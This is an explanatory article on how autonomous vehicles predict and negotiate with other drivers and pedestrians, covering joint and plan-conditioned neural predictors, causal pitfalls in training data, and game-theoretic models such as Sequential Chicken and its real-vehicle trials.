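Together, the forecasts assign half of the probability to outcomes that never happen. An automated vehicle driving behind A would predict a crash ahead in a quarter of encounters and a standstill in another quarter. More data would not help, because each forecast is already correct on its own.

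*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term "marginal prediction" for forecasting each road user's movements separately. Joint prediction forecasts several road users' movements together, so they form one consistent scene. Most research competitions have tested marginal prediction, which takes less computation and is easier to score, but newer ones also include joint prediction.

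If the automated vehicle is car A, its planner needs a prediction of what B will do if A follows a particular plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that a forecast that ignores the plan has to allow for everything the vehicle might do. In the example, B always yields when A goes and never yields when A waits, so averaging the two cases gives a forecast that B yields half the time, which is wrong for either plan.

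*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) shows how the forecast for a pedestrian can depend on what a vehicle does. In a recorded scene with a pedestrian and a turning vehicle, the model first forecast the pedestrian alone, and the most likely path led across the road. When the model was given the vehicle's turn as input, the most likely forecast was that the pedestrian would wait.

### How learned joint predictors work

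Learned predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Seff and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo used a public Waymo dataset of 1.1 million nine-second examples. The model receives the first second of each example and forecasts the other eight.

The first stage, an encoder, turns the lanes, the traffic lights and each road user's recent movements into lists of numbers. It then uses an operation called attention to update each list with information from the others, so the numbers for a turning car can reflect the cyclist beside it as well as the car's own speed.

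The second stage has to produce the forecast, and the number of possible combinations of paths grows quickly with the number of road users. If each road user has six plausible paths, two road users have 36 combinations and eight have about 1.7 million.

An older model, M2I, reduced the work by first predicting which of two road users influences the other. In each recorded pair used for training, a hand-written rule labels whoever reaches the shared space first as the influencer and the other as the reactor. In a new scene, where nobody has arrived yet, a network trained on those labels predicts which is which. M2I then forecasts the influencer alone, and forecasts the reactor separately for each path the influencer might take. For example, an oncoming car might have a 70% chance of driving straight on and a 30% chance of turning off early. A car waiting to turn left across its path might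 yield 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The chance that the oncoming car drives straight on and the other yields is then 70% × 90%, or 63%. The two can be multiplied because the 90% already assumes that the oncoming car drives straight on.

*FJMP* (2022) extends this to chains, in which one car influences a second and the second influences a third. In two of its examples, the model correctly identified the influencer but forecast the wrong path for it, which made the reactor's forecast wrong too. The model also requires influence to run one way, which doesn't fit a game of chicken, where each driver reacts to the other.

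MotionLM lets influence run both ways by building the forecast in small steps. It works like a language model, which writes text by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of a word, called a token. MotionLM's tokens are movements. There are 169 of them, from 13 options along each of two axes, and each one covers half a second. A zero means "move as in the previous half second". For two cars at the unmarked junction, a forecast might run as follows:

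1. The model assigns a probability to every token for each car and draws one token for A and one for B. Both cars happen to roll forward.
2. The model now takes both moves into account. The cars are converging, so braking becomes more likely for each. This time it draws "continue" for A and "brake" for B.
3. B's braking makes A more likely to carry on, and A's progress makes B more likely to keep braking.
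4. After 16 steps, the model has eight seconds of movement in which A went first and B yielded.

Within a time step, neither car can respond to the other's new move. Seff and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that drivers generally need at least half a second to take their foot off the accelerator after a vehicle ahead brakes.

Each run gives one possible future, so the researchers repeat the process up to 512 times for each copy of the model and sort the results into six joint forecasts. If A goes first in 60% of the runs, the forecast probability of A going first is roughly 60%.

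The paths this model forecast for the two road users collided in 2.9% of scenes, compared with 4.0% for a version in which neither could respond to the other's moves. Even the lower rate is far above the rate at which real drivers collide when they interact.

In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the same step-by-step method with a different vocabulary. They cut recorded tracks into half-second pieces and grouped similar pieces to make the tokens, and they divided the map into pieces of at most five metres. During training they added small errors to the recorded movements. Without these errors, the model would train only on the positions of competent drivers and would not learn to recover from its own mistakes, which can build up until a simulated car leaves the road.

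SMART takes less than 10 milliseconds per step on average. It transfers fairly well to new places. A version trained without Waymo's data scored 0.72 on Waymo's benchmark for realistic simulated traffic, compared with 0.76 for a version trained with it. Wu and colleagues built SMART to generate such traffic, and wrote that its use for prediction and planning still needed to be verified.

### How accurate joint forecasts are

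Prediction models learn from recordings of traffic, each of which shows only one outcome. A car that yielded might easily have gone, but the recording doesn't include that alternative. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mode-as-Sequence* that training usually corrects only the forecast closest to what happened, so the model tends to produce several near-copies of one outcome. This is a serious fault when two cars are in conflict over right of way, because six forecasts that the other car will yield give no warning that it might go.

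One prediction model puts its forecasts in order, and each one takes account of those before it. Training rewards the earliest forecast that matches the recording and pushes the rest towards other outcomes. A version of this model won Waymo's 2025 Interaction Prediction Challenge, where entrants may submit six joint forecasts per scene. Its closest forecast ended an average of 1.7 metres from the road users' true positions, compared with 2.1 metres for the next best entry.

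The winner still missed in 38% of cases, meaning that none of its six forecasts came close enough to what the road users did. The next best rate was 42%, and a simple baseline missed in 78%. MotionLM, which also forecast two interacting road users, missed in 41% in 2023, so the miss rate has fallen only slightly since then. A model can miss even when it gets the order right, for example if it correctly forecasts that B will yield but has B stop several metres too early.

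### Forecasts that depend on the vehicle's plan

SMART's step-by-step method makes it easy to predict how others would respond to a plan. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) converts a four-second plan into eight tokens. At each step, SMART draws a move for every road user, and the software then replaces the automated vehicle's move with the planned one, so everyone else's next move responds to the plan. The planner does this for five plans that differ in path and speed, adjusts each to suit the forecast responses, and picks the best.

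To see what the conditional forecasts contributed, the researchers replaced them with two simpler kinds and ran the planner in simulation. The scores below are out of 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. The second column covers scenes where an established rule-based planner had done badly.

| Forecast | Lane changes | Hard scenes of many types |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, depends on the plan | 89.1 | 85.4 |
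| Learned, ignores the plan | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Forecasts conditioned on the vehicle's plan helped with lane changes, where the vehicle often needs someone to make room, and made no real difference elsewhere. In lane changes, a learned forecast that ignored the plan did no better than assuming nobody would change speed. But there were only 30 lane-change scenes, so a few of them could account for much of the improvement.

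A forecast of how other road users will respond applies only to the plan it was made for. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that other drivers react to the general manoeuvre rather than its exact details, so the planner can make small adjustments without a new forecast. When they removed the penalty for straying from the original plan, the vehicle made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than six points. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

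Conditional forecasts can also make a planner too bold. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) simulated merges from a slip road in front of drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Each planner used SMART and made 20 runs.

| Planner's forecasts | Collisions | Average time to merge |
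|---|---|---|
| Ignore the plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Depend on the plan, three simpler versions | 15–25% | 7.5–9.1 s |
| Depend on the plan, full version | 0% | 8.3 s |

The simpler versions merged sooner but crashed more often than the planner that did not account for its own influence on other drivers. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to the type of forecast, which treats the vehicle as the leader and everyone else as followers, so the planner chooses its actions as if others will get out of the way. One of the simpler versions considered only the single most likely response to each plan. The full version draws several responses and reweights them as the forecast unfolds, so it continues to account for drivers who may not cooperate. It had no collisions, which is encouraging, but it was tested in few runs. A planner that crashed in 10% of merges would still complete 20 without a collision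 about one time in eight.

### Observed yielding and caused yielding

The recordings themselves are a more basic cause of overconfidence. Human drivers mostly go when they can see that it is safe, so the recordings contain many cases in which a driver went and the other car yielded, but these cases don't show that the other car yielded because the driver went.

Take 100 recorded encounters between a driver and another car:

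| Other car at the start | Encounters | Driver goes | Other car yields when the driver goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already braking | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Not braking | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 82 |

The other car yielded after 82 of the 85 decisions to go, or 96%. A model that learns only from these totals will predict a 96% chance of yielding whenever a vehicle goes. With the earlier junction payoffs, going is worthwhile when that chance is above about 95%, so a planner using this model would go every time. But in 80 of those 82 cases, the other car was already giving way. In the 5 cases where it was not, it yielded only twice, or 40% of the time. At 40%, going loses 60 seconds on average and yielding loses 4.4.

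The model wrongly treats an automated vehicle's own decision to go as evidence that the other car is giving way. The other car is already braking in 80% of all encounters, but in 94% (80 of 85) of those in which the driver goes, because braking persuades drivers to go. Seeing a human driver go is therefore good evidence that the other car is giving way, but an automated vehicle's decision to go can't change what the other car was doing beforehand.

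*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and traces it to a hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome. The remedy is to treat the vehicle's action as an intervention, a change imposed from outside, which gives information about what happens next but not about what came before. In the example, that means keeping the original mix of encounters. If the vehicle went every time, the other car would yield in all of the 80% and in 40% of the remaining 20%, or 88% overall, which is already too low to justify going without looking first.

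If the model's input includes the hidden cause, in this case whether the other car is braking, the model will learn the two rows of the table separately and give the right answer for each. But tracks of position and speed leave out a nod or a wave, and they may not show that a driver has just lifted off the accelerator. Even the 40% may be too high, because the five drivers who went without seeing any braking may have had some other reason to expect the other car to yield.

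A related error occurs when a model uses a vehicle's later planned movements to predict what other road users will do before then. Seff and colleagues describe an automated vehicle stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the vehicle behind moves off, the car in front has nearly always moved first. If the planner gives the model advance information that the automated vehicle will drive forward in three seconds, the model will predict that the car in front is about to leave and rate the plan as safe, even though the vehicle would actually drive into the back of a stationary car.

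MotionLM avoids this by revealing the planned movement one step at a time, so a road user's forecast move can depend only on what has already happened. When the researchers gave the model the whole plan at once, its forecasts matched the recordings better. Its main accuracy score rose by 8.2% over separate forecasts, compared with 3.7% with the step-by-step plan. Choosing a predictor by its accuracy on recordings can therefore favour one that is more dangerous to plan with. Revealing the plan step by step doesn't remove hidden causes, though, and Seff and colleagues don't claim that their model can learn what causes what.

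*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a left turn. A model can forecast what will happen if the vehicle waits, creeps or accelerates, but its forecasts do not establish how people would have responded to the two options the vehicle did not choose. According to Rahmani and colleagues, earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not address this question.

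### Experiments that set the vehicle's behaviour

To find out directly how drivers respond when a vehicle proceeds, researchers can make it proceed regardless of what the drivers are doing and observe their reactions. The experiment described earlier, in which trained pedestrians stepped out in front of ordinary drivers, used this method. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar experiment with an automated vehicle.

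Fifty licensed drivers in New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car up to a four-way junction with yield signs. An automated car matched their speed so that both cars arrived at about the same time. It always yielded, never yielded, or decided with the help of a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The researchers also varied who had right of way, and left it ambiguous in one layout.

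The table shows how often the automated car crossed first, calculated from the published trial counts. Each row covers about 200 trials.

| Automated car's behaviour | It had right of way | The driver had right of way | Ambiguous | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 96% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Imitates human drivers | 55% | 31% | 40% | 42% |
| Always yields | 28% | 19% | 27% | 24% |

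When the car never yielded, right of way made almost no difference. Drivers who were entitled to go first gave way in 70 of 74 trials. The car's behaviour caused them to yield, because it did not depend on what they were doing. One would expect the same in a game of chicken against an opponent who has visibly committed to not yielding. The car that always yielded still crossed first in about a quarter of trials, presumably because some drivers waited too and the car eventually went.

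The 95% may not hold on real roads, because nobody can be hurt in a simulator and the participants were 27.5 years old on average. The trials also measured who crossed first, which gives little information about how hard drivers had to brake or how close the cars came.

Broaddus and colleagues fitted response maps to learn more than who went first. A response map is a formula that gives the driver's acceleration or braking from the recent positions of both cars. Theirs is a weighted sum of three seconds of positions, with a half-second delay for the driver to react. In one layout where the automated car crossed first, drivers braked as the yielding and human-like cars approached, but accelerated with the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be clear in time. In the ambiguous layout, drivers began to accelerate earlier when they faced the yielding car.

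These maps are weaker evidence than the counts. The researchers fitted separate maps for trials in which the driver crossed first and trials in which the automated car did, which sorts drivers by how they responded. Nearly every driver let the car that never yielded go first, but only about a quarter let the yielding car do so, and those may have been the most cautious. A difference between the two maps may therefore reflect different drivers as well as different responses. The test of fit is also lenient. All 31 maps had an average squared error below 1, but because acceleration was scaled from −1 to 1, always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1.

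Such experiments are most useful to developers of a predictor trained on recordings as a check on its conditional forecasts. Developers can give the predictor the start of each trial and the automated car's movements, then compare the share of drivers it forecasts will yield with the share who did. If the forecast is 96% and the measured share is 40%, they can correct the estimate or add the trials to the training data. The trials also supply many cases where a vehicle goes although nobody has made room, which are scarce in recordings. The example of 100 encounters included only five, and two yields out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. An experiment with 50 such cases and 20 yields would narrow the range to between 26% and 55%, and even 55% is too low for the planner to have the car go.

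## Crossing pedestrians and the vehicle that always stops

In the New York experiment, nearly every driver gave way to an automated car that never yielded. Camara and Fox wrote in 2022 that most automated vehicles, however, are programmed to stop for pedestrians in their path or steer around them, for legal and safety reasons. If pedestrians notice this, they may no longer wait.

### Why pedestrians might stop waiting

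*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) describes a person crossing in front of a car as a game with two moves. The pedestrian first crosses or stays on the pavement, and the car then brakes or keeps going. Solving such a game starts with the last move. With the payoffs used for the unmarked junction, a car facing a pedestrian in the road loses 4 seconds by braking and 100 by driving on, so it brakes. A pedestrian who foresees this will cross, because crossing loses nothing and waiting loses 4 seconds.

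Human drivers would also rather brake than hit someone, yet people still wait for them. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that they wait because the driver may be drunk or not looking, and the pedestrian has far more to lose. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, as assumed earlier, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance that the car will not yield exceeds about 1 in 200,000, and nobody can be sure enough of a stranger to rule out a chance that small. Millard-Ball expects people to be much surer of a vehicle that is never drunk or distracted and always obeys the law, and so to cross in front of it whenever they like.

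Automated vehicles would then be slow in dense city centres, and some people would walk or cycle instead. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences, fewer crossings and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or could redesign their streets around people on foot. The delay depends on how often pedestrians step out. A vehicle that loses four seconds to each one loses about 7% of its time if somebody steps out every minute, and stands still only if somebody steps out every four seconds.

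The argument holds only if pedestrians leave the vehicle enough room to brake and know that it is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that while streets contain both automated and human-driven cars, people who can't tell them apart may keep waiting. This uncertainty would not stop people from stepping in front of a driverless shuttle, which anyone can recognise.

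### What people did around driverless shuttles

Shuttles of this kind ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, between 2014 and 2016. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of video from onboard cameras and sorted 516 interactions by what the other road user did.

| Other road user's behaviour | Interactions |
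|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 225 |
| Crossed ahead of it | 186 |
| Changed path as it approached | 63 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 37 |
| Deliberately tested it | 5 |

In two of the five tests, men in Trikala jumped out to see whether the shuttle would stop. In another, two teenage boys in La Rochelle ran back and forth in front of it. The five tests amount to one in about 100 interactions, or one every 4.7 hours. *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) cites the same trials for a rate of around one every three hours, which the published count does not support. People stopped for the shuttle seven times as often as they tested it. In Trikala, they stopped for it more often than expected at zebra crossings, where pedestrians had priority.

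The count of five probably understates how often people took advantage. Someone who calmly walked across because they were sure the shuttle would stop would count as crossing ahead, and the video cannot show whether they would have waited for a human driver. Madigan and colleagues add that many people in the footage had probably met a shuttle only once or twice. But the shuttles had been running for about four months in each town before filming, so local people had time to learn how they behaved. The shuttles still averaged 7 to 14 km/h along their routes.

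*How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) lists risky behaviours filmed during pilot projects in Norway, including other road users overtaking shuttles dangerously and failing to give way to them.

Courtesy may be one reason pedestrians hold back from crossing in front of a vehicle that will stop for them. *Stopping aside* (2023) describes stepping out of someone's way as a social act for which people often show thanks. An empty vehicle has nobody to thank a pedestrian, so this restraint might weaken as people get used to driverless traffic, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

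### Sequential Chicken

Sequential Chicken, Fox, Camara and Markkula's repeated form of the game of chicken, models how a vehicle could negotiate with pedestrians instead of always stopping. A pedestrian and a vehicle each move along a line of boxes towards the point where their paths cross. On every turn, both choose at the same time between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. They cannot swerve, signal or stop completely. The model leaves out stopping because if both players stopped, they could wait forever and the calculation would never end.

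Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be the value of the game to each player, in seconds, when the vehicle is *y* boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is *x* boxes away. In ordinary chicken, each cell of the payoff table contains a final result. Here it contains the value of the game that the two moves lead to:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
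| **Vehicle FAST** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

To fill in the table, one starts at the crossing point, where the results are known, and works outwards.

A simplified version is short enough to solve by hand. Let each turn last one second, so that a SLOW turn puts a player half a second behind, and let a crash cost 3 seconds. Suppose that a lead of one box is enough for the leader to pass first, after which both go FAST. Then only ties need solving, and the players crash if they are still tied in box 1 or box 0. (The published model is stricter. It counts a crash whenever both players are in those last two boxes, so a one-box lead can be too small.)

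If the players are tied two boxes away, any matching choice leads to a crash. The pedestrian's payoff comes first:

| | Vehicle FAST | Vehicle SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian FAST** | −3, −3 | 0, −0.5 |
| **Pedestrian SLOW** | −0.5, 0 | −3.5, −3.5 |

Let *q* be the probability that the vehicle chooses SLOW. The pedestrian's average payoff is −3(1 − *q*) for FAST and −0.5 − 3*q* for SLOW. These are equal when *q* = 5/12, or about 42%. By symmetry, the pedestrian also chooses SLOW about 42% of the time, and each player's average payoff is −1.75 seconds.

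In a tie at three boxes, if both go FAST, they reach box 1 and crash, and they lose 3 seconds. If both go SLOW, they lose half a second and then play the two-box game, so that cell is worth −0.5 − 1.75, or −2.25. Solving as before gives *q* = 53% and a value of −1.42. At four boxes, both going FAST leads to the two-box game (−1.75) and both going SLOW leads to the three-box game (−0.5 − 1.42), which gives *q* = 39%. The table gives the results for further boxes and for a crash penalty of 100 seconds.

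| Boxes from the crossing point | Chance of yielding on this turn if a crash costs 3 s | If a crash costs 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1% | 10% |
| 14 | 3% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 51% |
| 6 | 29% | 60% |
| 4 | 39% | 59% |
| 3 | 53% | 66% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |

Far from the crossing point, two players who both go FAST just play another round, so neither has much reason to lose half a second by yielding. Yielding becomes more attractive near the crossing point because few rounds are left. The chance of yielding dips in the last row because going SLOW together no longer leads to another round. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the same pattern in the full model, where the chance of yielding climbs gradually towards one half. A higher crash cost makes people start yielding further away, so researchers can estimate that cost from where people begin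 to slow down.

In the simplified version, players who are both ten boxes away still crash in about 8% of encounters if a crash counts as a loss of 3 seconds, and in 1.2% if it counts as a loss of 100 seconds.

Each round also has the two lopsided equilibria of ordinary chicken, in which one side always yields. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues explain that the model chooses between them by starting with an equal mixture of the strategies from all the reasonable equilibria, then letting each player adjust repeatedly to the other until neither changes. They argue that two rational players would settle on the result without communicating.

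This choice matters more when the players are unequal, as a pedestrian and a car are. Camara and Fox report that the player with more to lose yields more often. According to Soni and Fox, the pedestrian's chance of yielding stays the same and the car's falls. An ordinary mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result, because the car's chance of yielding must leave the pedestrian indifferent between yielding and going. The car therefore yields more often to a pedestrian who fears a crash more. Predictions about who will yield may thus depend as much on how the equilibrium is chosen as on the pedestrians themselves.

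### A small chance of not yielding

Camara and Fox propose that an automated vehicle should follow the model's strategy. It would usually yield to a pedestrian who keeps going, but occasionally it would not, and in even fewer encounters it would hit someone. They argue that this threat would persuade some pedestrians to wait, so the vehicle would make progress and the vast majority of encounters would end without a collision.

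In theory, a chance just above 1 in 200,000 that a vehicle will not yield is enough to deter the pedestrian in the earlier example. But pedestrians could not learn of such a small threat from experience. Someone who stepped out in front of ten of these vehicles every day would meet one that did not yield about once every 55 years. People would have to hear about the programming and believe it. If they ignored it and stepped out a million times a day across a large city, vehicles would fail to yield about five times a day.

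Camara and Fox themselves raise severe legal and ethical objections, and they call deliberate crashes undesirable and unethical. Engineers have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and there is almost no precedent for a civilian system that harms people on purpose, even to benefit a larger number. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian because its programmers had decided that it should sometimes drive on, a court might treat the decision as premeditation and the death as murder rather than manslaughter. The UK Law Commission has considered the model in its work on automated vehicles, which raised the question of whether a machine may lawfully impose any penalty on people in a public place.

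Their main reply is that the equations require only that pressing on sometimes carries a penalty for the pedestrian, which need not be a collision. A designer can therefore replace a rare, terrible penalty with a frequent, mild one. Their suggestions include sounding a horn, spraying water and driving uncomfortably close.

### Personal space instead of collisions

Camara and Fox have developed the last of these furthest. They start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's observation that people keep different distances depending on how they are interacting. Hall's personal zone extends from 0.45 to 1.2 metres, and his social zone from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. For traffic, they divide the space in front of a moving vehicle according to who can still prevent a collision.

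A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second that needs half a second to react covers 2.5 metres before it brakes and about 1.8 metres while braking on a dry road, so nobody can prevent a collision with a person less than 4.3 metres ahead. If the vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 1.3 seconds to get clear, and the vehicle covers 6.4 metres in that time. Beyond 6.4 metres, the pedestrian can get clear even if the vehicle doesn't brake. Between 4.3 and 6.4 metres, the pedestrian is safe only if it does. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the trust zone's calculated size is within 4% of that of Hall's social zone.

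This match may explain why people keep the distances they do, but it doesn't show that entering the zone would make a pedestrian yield. The penalty also has to be large enough. With the junction payoffs, a pedestrian who finds the discomfort as bad as losing ten seconds would wait only if the vehicle inflicted it in more than 45% of encounters. A penalty of less than four seconds would never work, because the pedestrian would lose more than that by waiting.

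Using closeness as a mild penalty also brings back some of the collision risk that the method was meant to remove. A horn is unpleasant even when the car is stationary, but a car that drives close to people frightens them because it might hit them. Each close approach leaves less room for a late reaction or a stumble.

Camara and Fox acknowledge that the law on small deliberate harms is unclear. The closest case they find is an experiment, controversial in 2014, in which Facebook showed some users sadder news without their consent to study the effect on them. They also mention reports that Shenzhen in China has tested face recognition to fine jaywalkers. Fines would deter people without any car driving at them, but a vehicle that identified pedestrians would raise problems under data-protection law, and one that guessed their behaviour from age or sex might raise problems under equality law.

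### The first test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox published the first trial of Sequential Chicken on a real automated vehicle in April 2026. Their vehicle carries one passenger and follows a planned path. Every half second, its software estimates when the vehicle and the pedestrian will reach the point where their paths cross. If they would arrive too close together for one to clear the point first, the software randomly chooses FAST or SLOW using the model's probabilities, and SLOW halves the speed. The controller treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

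Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings. The vehicle's firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second. To match this, volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them from a normal 1.4 metres per second to about 0.4. A safety operator sat in the vehicle, holding down a handle that cut the power when released. The volunteers read in their instructions that the vehicle would change its speed either to let people pass or to try to pass first, and that anyone the operator had to save would count as "dead" and fail that crossing.

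The recordings contained 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, moments when the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet. Volunteers chose SLOW at once in 150 of the conflict states, or 26%. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. These shares are poor evidence of who has the advantage, because the operator started the vehicle closer after each encounter in which the pedestrian went first, and further back after each one in which the vehicle did. Soni and Fox also did not test a vehicle that always yields, so the trial cannot show how much progress the strategy gains by comparison.

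The model described fairly well where people slowed down. Almost nobody had yielded by the time they were four metres from the crossing point, but nearly everybody had by the end. The fit was poor in the last metre, where the model predicts that about half of people yield on each turn, but nearly all of them did. However, few pedestrians got that far without yielding. The best-fitting crash cost was 3 seconds.

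Soni and Fox do not suggest that people would accept being hit by a car to save three seconds. They point first to the safety operator. After each of the three emergency stops, the volunteer said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The other volunteers may have relied on the operator too. The vehicle was also so slow that a collision was unlikely to hurt. A car at 30 km/h is about 40 times as fast and carries about 1,700 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The volunteers may mainly have been avoiding a failed crossing or the discomfort of nearly touching the vehicle, since the model counts it as a crash whenever both players are in the same box.

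The vehicle's low speed also changes how much time volunteers lose by yielding, which affects the estimated crash penalty. Multiplying every payoff in the model by ten leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data can determine only the ratio between the crash penalty and the time lost by yielding. In the simplified version, the crash penalty is 3 seconds, six times the half second lost on a SLOW turn. But at 0.2 metres per second, a vehicle 1.5 metres long takes 7.5 seconds to clear a point. If volunteers expected to lose five seconds by yielding, the same behaviour would imply a crash penalty of 30 seconds.

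The vehicle's own strategy may also have lowered the estimate. The fit assumes that both players have the same crash cost, but the controller set it at 100 seconds. In the simplified version, a vehicle with that setting yields 60% of the time at six boxes, while the 3-second model predicts 29%. Over 20 crossings, volunteers could have pressed on because they noticed how often the vehicle slowed down. The fit would then underestimate how much they minded a crash.

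### Board games and virtual reality

The same research group had estimated the crash cost in three other settings. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) had 16 people play Sequential Chicken in pairs as a board game, choosing their moves with cards. In some rounds, the first player through won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided. In the next study, 18 people made their moves by walking on a floor grid.

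| Setting | People | Best-fit crash cost |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 16 | about zero |
| Floor grid, one move every two seconds or so | 18 | two thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds |
| Virtual-reality road, car at 15 to 30 km/h | 11 | too high to measure |
| Real vehicle at up to 0.2 m/s | 27 | 3 seconds |

The researchers suspected that people in the first two studies were playing to win instead of behaving as they would in the street. In a later review, Camara and Fox give an estimate of about 3 seconds for pairs of people walking towards each other in the laboratory. This matches the estimate for the real vehicle, although those pairs risked nothing worse than bumping into each other.

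Virtual reality made people far more cautious, and they crossed ahead of the car in only 6 of 55 encounters. The fitted value of their time was zero, which implies no upper limit on the number of seconds they would give up to avoid a crash, though a large finite number fit the data almost as well. But Merat, Camara and colleagues (2024), also using a game-playing car in virtual reality, found that people valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, which is equivalent to 0.16 seconds. These estimates are too far apart to use for setting the parameters of a vehicle on the road.

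The model also fitted less well in more lifelike scenes. The best fit treated 11% of moves as random on the floor grid, but 32% and 21% in two further virtual-reality experiments. The first used the same car, which never slowed below 15 km/h, and people crossed ahead of it in 12 of 130 encounters, or 9%. The second used a smaller vehicle, which could slow to 4 km/h, on a park path, and people crossed ahead of it in 30 of 88, or 34%. Camara and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower speed, which fits the prediction that people will take priority from a vehicle that gives way more fully. But only six people took part in the second experiment, and the vehicle's size and the surroundings changed along with its speed.

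## Planning a merge or turn as a game between drivers

A driver who meets another car at a merge or turn can brake, speed up or move over at any moment. A planner that models the encounter as a game has to make assumptions about who moves first, how far ahead the other driver reasons and what that driver wants.

### Committing first

The two cars at the unmarked junction choose at the same time, which makes this a simultaneous game, and nothing in the game determines which goes first. In a leader-follower game, car A moves first, anticipating that B will see the move and choose its best reply. If A goes, B does best to yield, because yielding loses 4 seconds and going loses 100. If A yields, B goes. A therefore goes and loses nothing.

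This works only if B notices and responds. Let ε be the chance that B carries on regardless. If A commits to going, A loses 100ε seconds on average. If A lets B go first, A loses 4 seconds. Committing is better only if

100ε < 4, so ε < 4%.

If a crash is as bad as a delay of 1,000,000 seconds, the limit falls to 1 in 250,000. In about 5% of trials in the New York simulator, drivers crossed ahead of the car that never yielded. Those trials did not necessarily end in crashes, but they show that some drivers do not follow when a car tries to lead.

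A real car can usually brake if the other driver does not respond. Suppose it stops in time in 99% of these cases, losing 6 seconds, and crashes in the other 1%. With the higher crash penalty, the limit on ε rises from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 2,500. But a driver who knows that the car will brake has less reason to yield, just as pedestrians have less reason to wait for a vehicle that always stops.

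The order of moves is an assumption in each car's planner. If both planners treat their own car as the leader, both cars go, and if both treat it as the follower, both cars wait. Two automated vehicles running identical software could easily take the same role unless a rule such as "the car on the right leads" gives them different ones.

### Drivers who reason only a few steps ahead

An equilibrium requires each driver's choice to be the best reply to the other's, which may demand more reasoning than people do at a junction. Level-k models limit the number of steps. At the unmarked junction, they might work as follows:

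- A level-0 driver goes without considering the other car.
- A level-1 driver expects to meet a level-0 driver, so yields.
- A level-2 driver expects to meet a level-1 driver, so goes.
- A level-3 driver expects to meet a level-2 driver, so yields.

Deeper reasoning doesn't make these drivers safer. A level-1 and a level-2 driver pass smoothly, but two level-1 drivers both stop and two level-2 drivers crash. The result also depends on what level-0 drivers do. If they always yield, drivers at every higher level reverse their choice of whether to yield.

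A planner therefore has to estimate the other driver's level. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie et al., 2026) describes an earlier method that does this with Bayesian inference and cognitive hierarchy theory, which is related to level-k but has each person expect others to be a mixture of lower-level reasoners. If the planner assumes the other driver is either level 1 and will yield or level 2 and will go, it should go only if the estimated probability of level 1 is at least 95%. The threshold is the same as for yielders and committed drivers because the payoffs are the same.

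Noisy-choice models instead assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*λ* × payoff), where *λ* measures how reliably the person chooses well. If two options differ by *D* seconds, the chance of choosing the worse one is

1 / (1 + exp(*λD*)).

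With *λ* = 0.05 per second, if the other car is yielding, the model gives a 44% probability that the driver also yields, which loses 5 seconds unnecessarily. If the other car is going, the model gives a 0.8% probability that the driver also goes, which loses 96 seconds more than yielding would. Because 0.8% is below the 4% limit, the model would support committing first.

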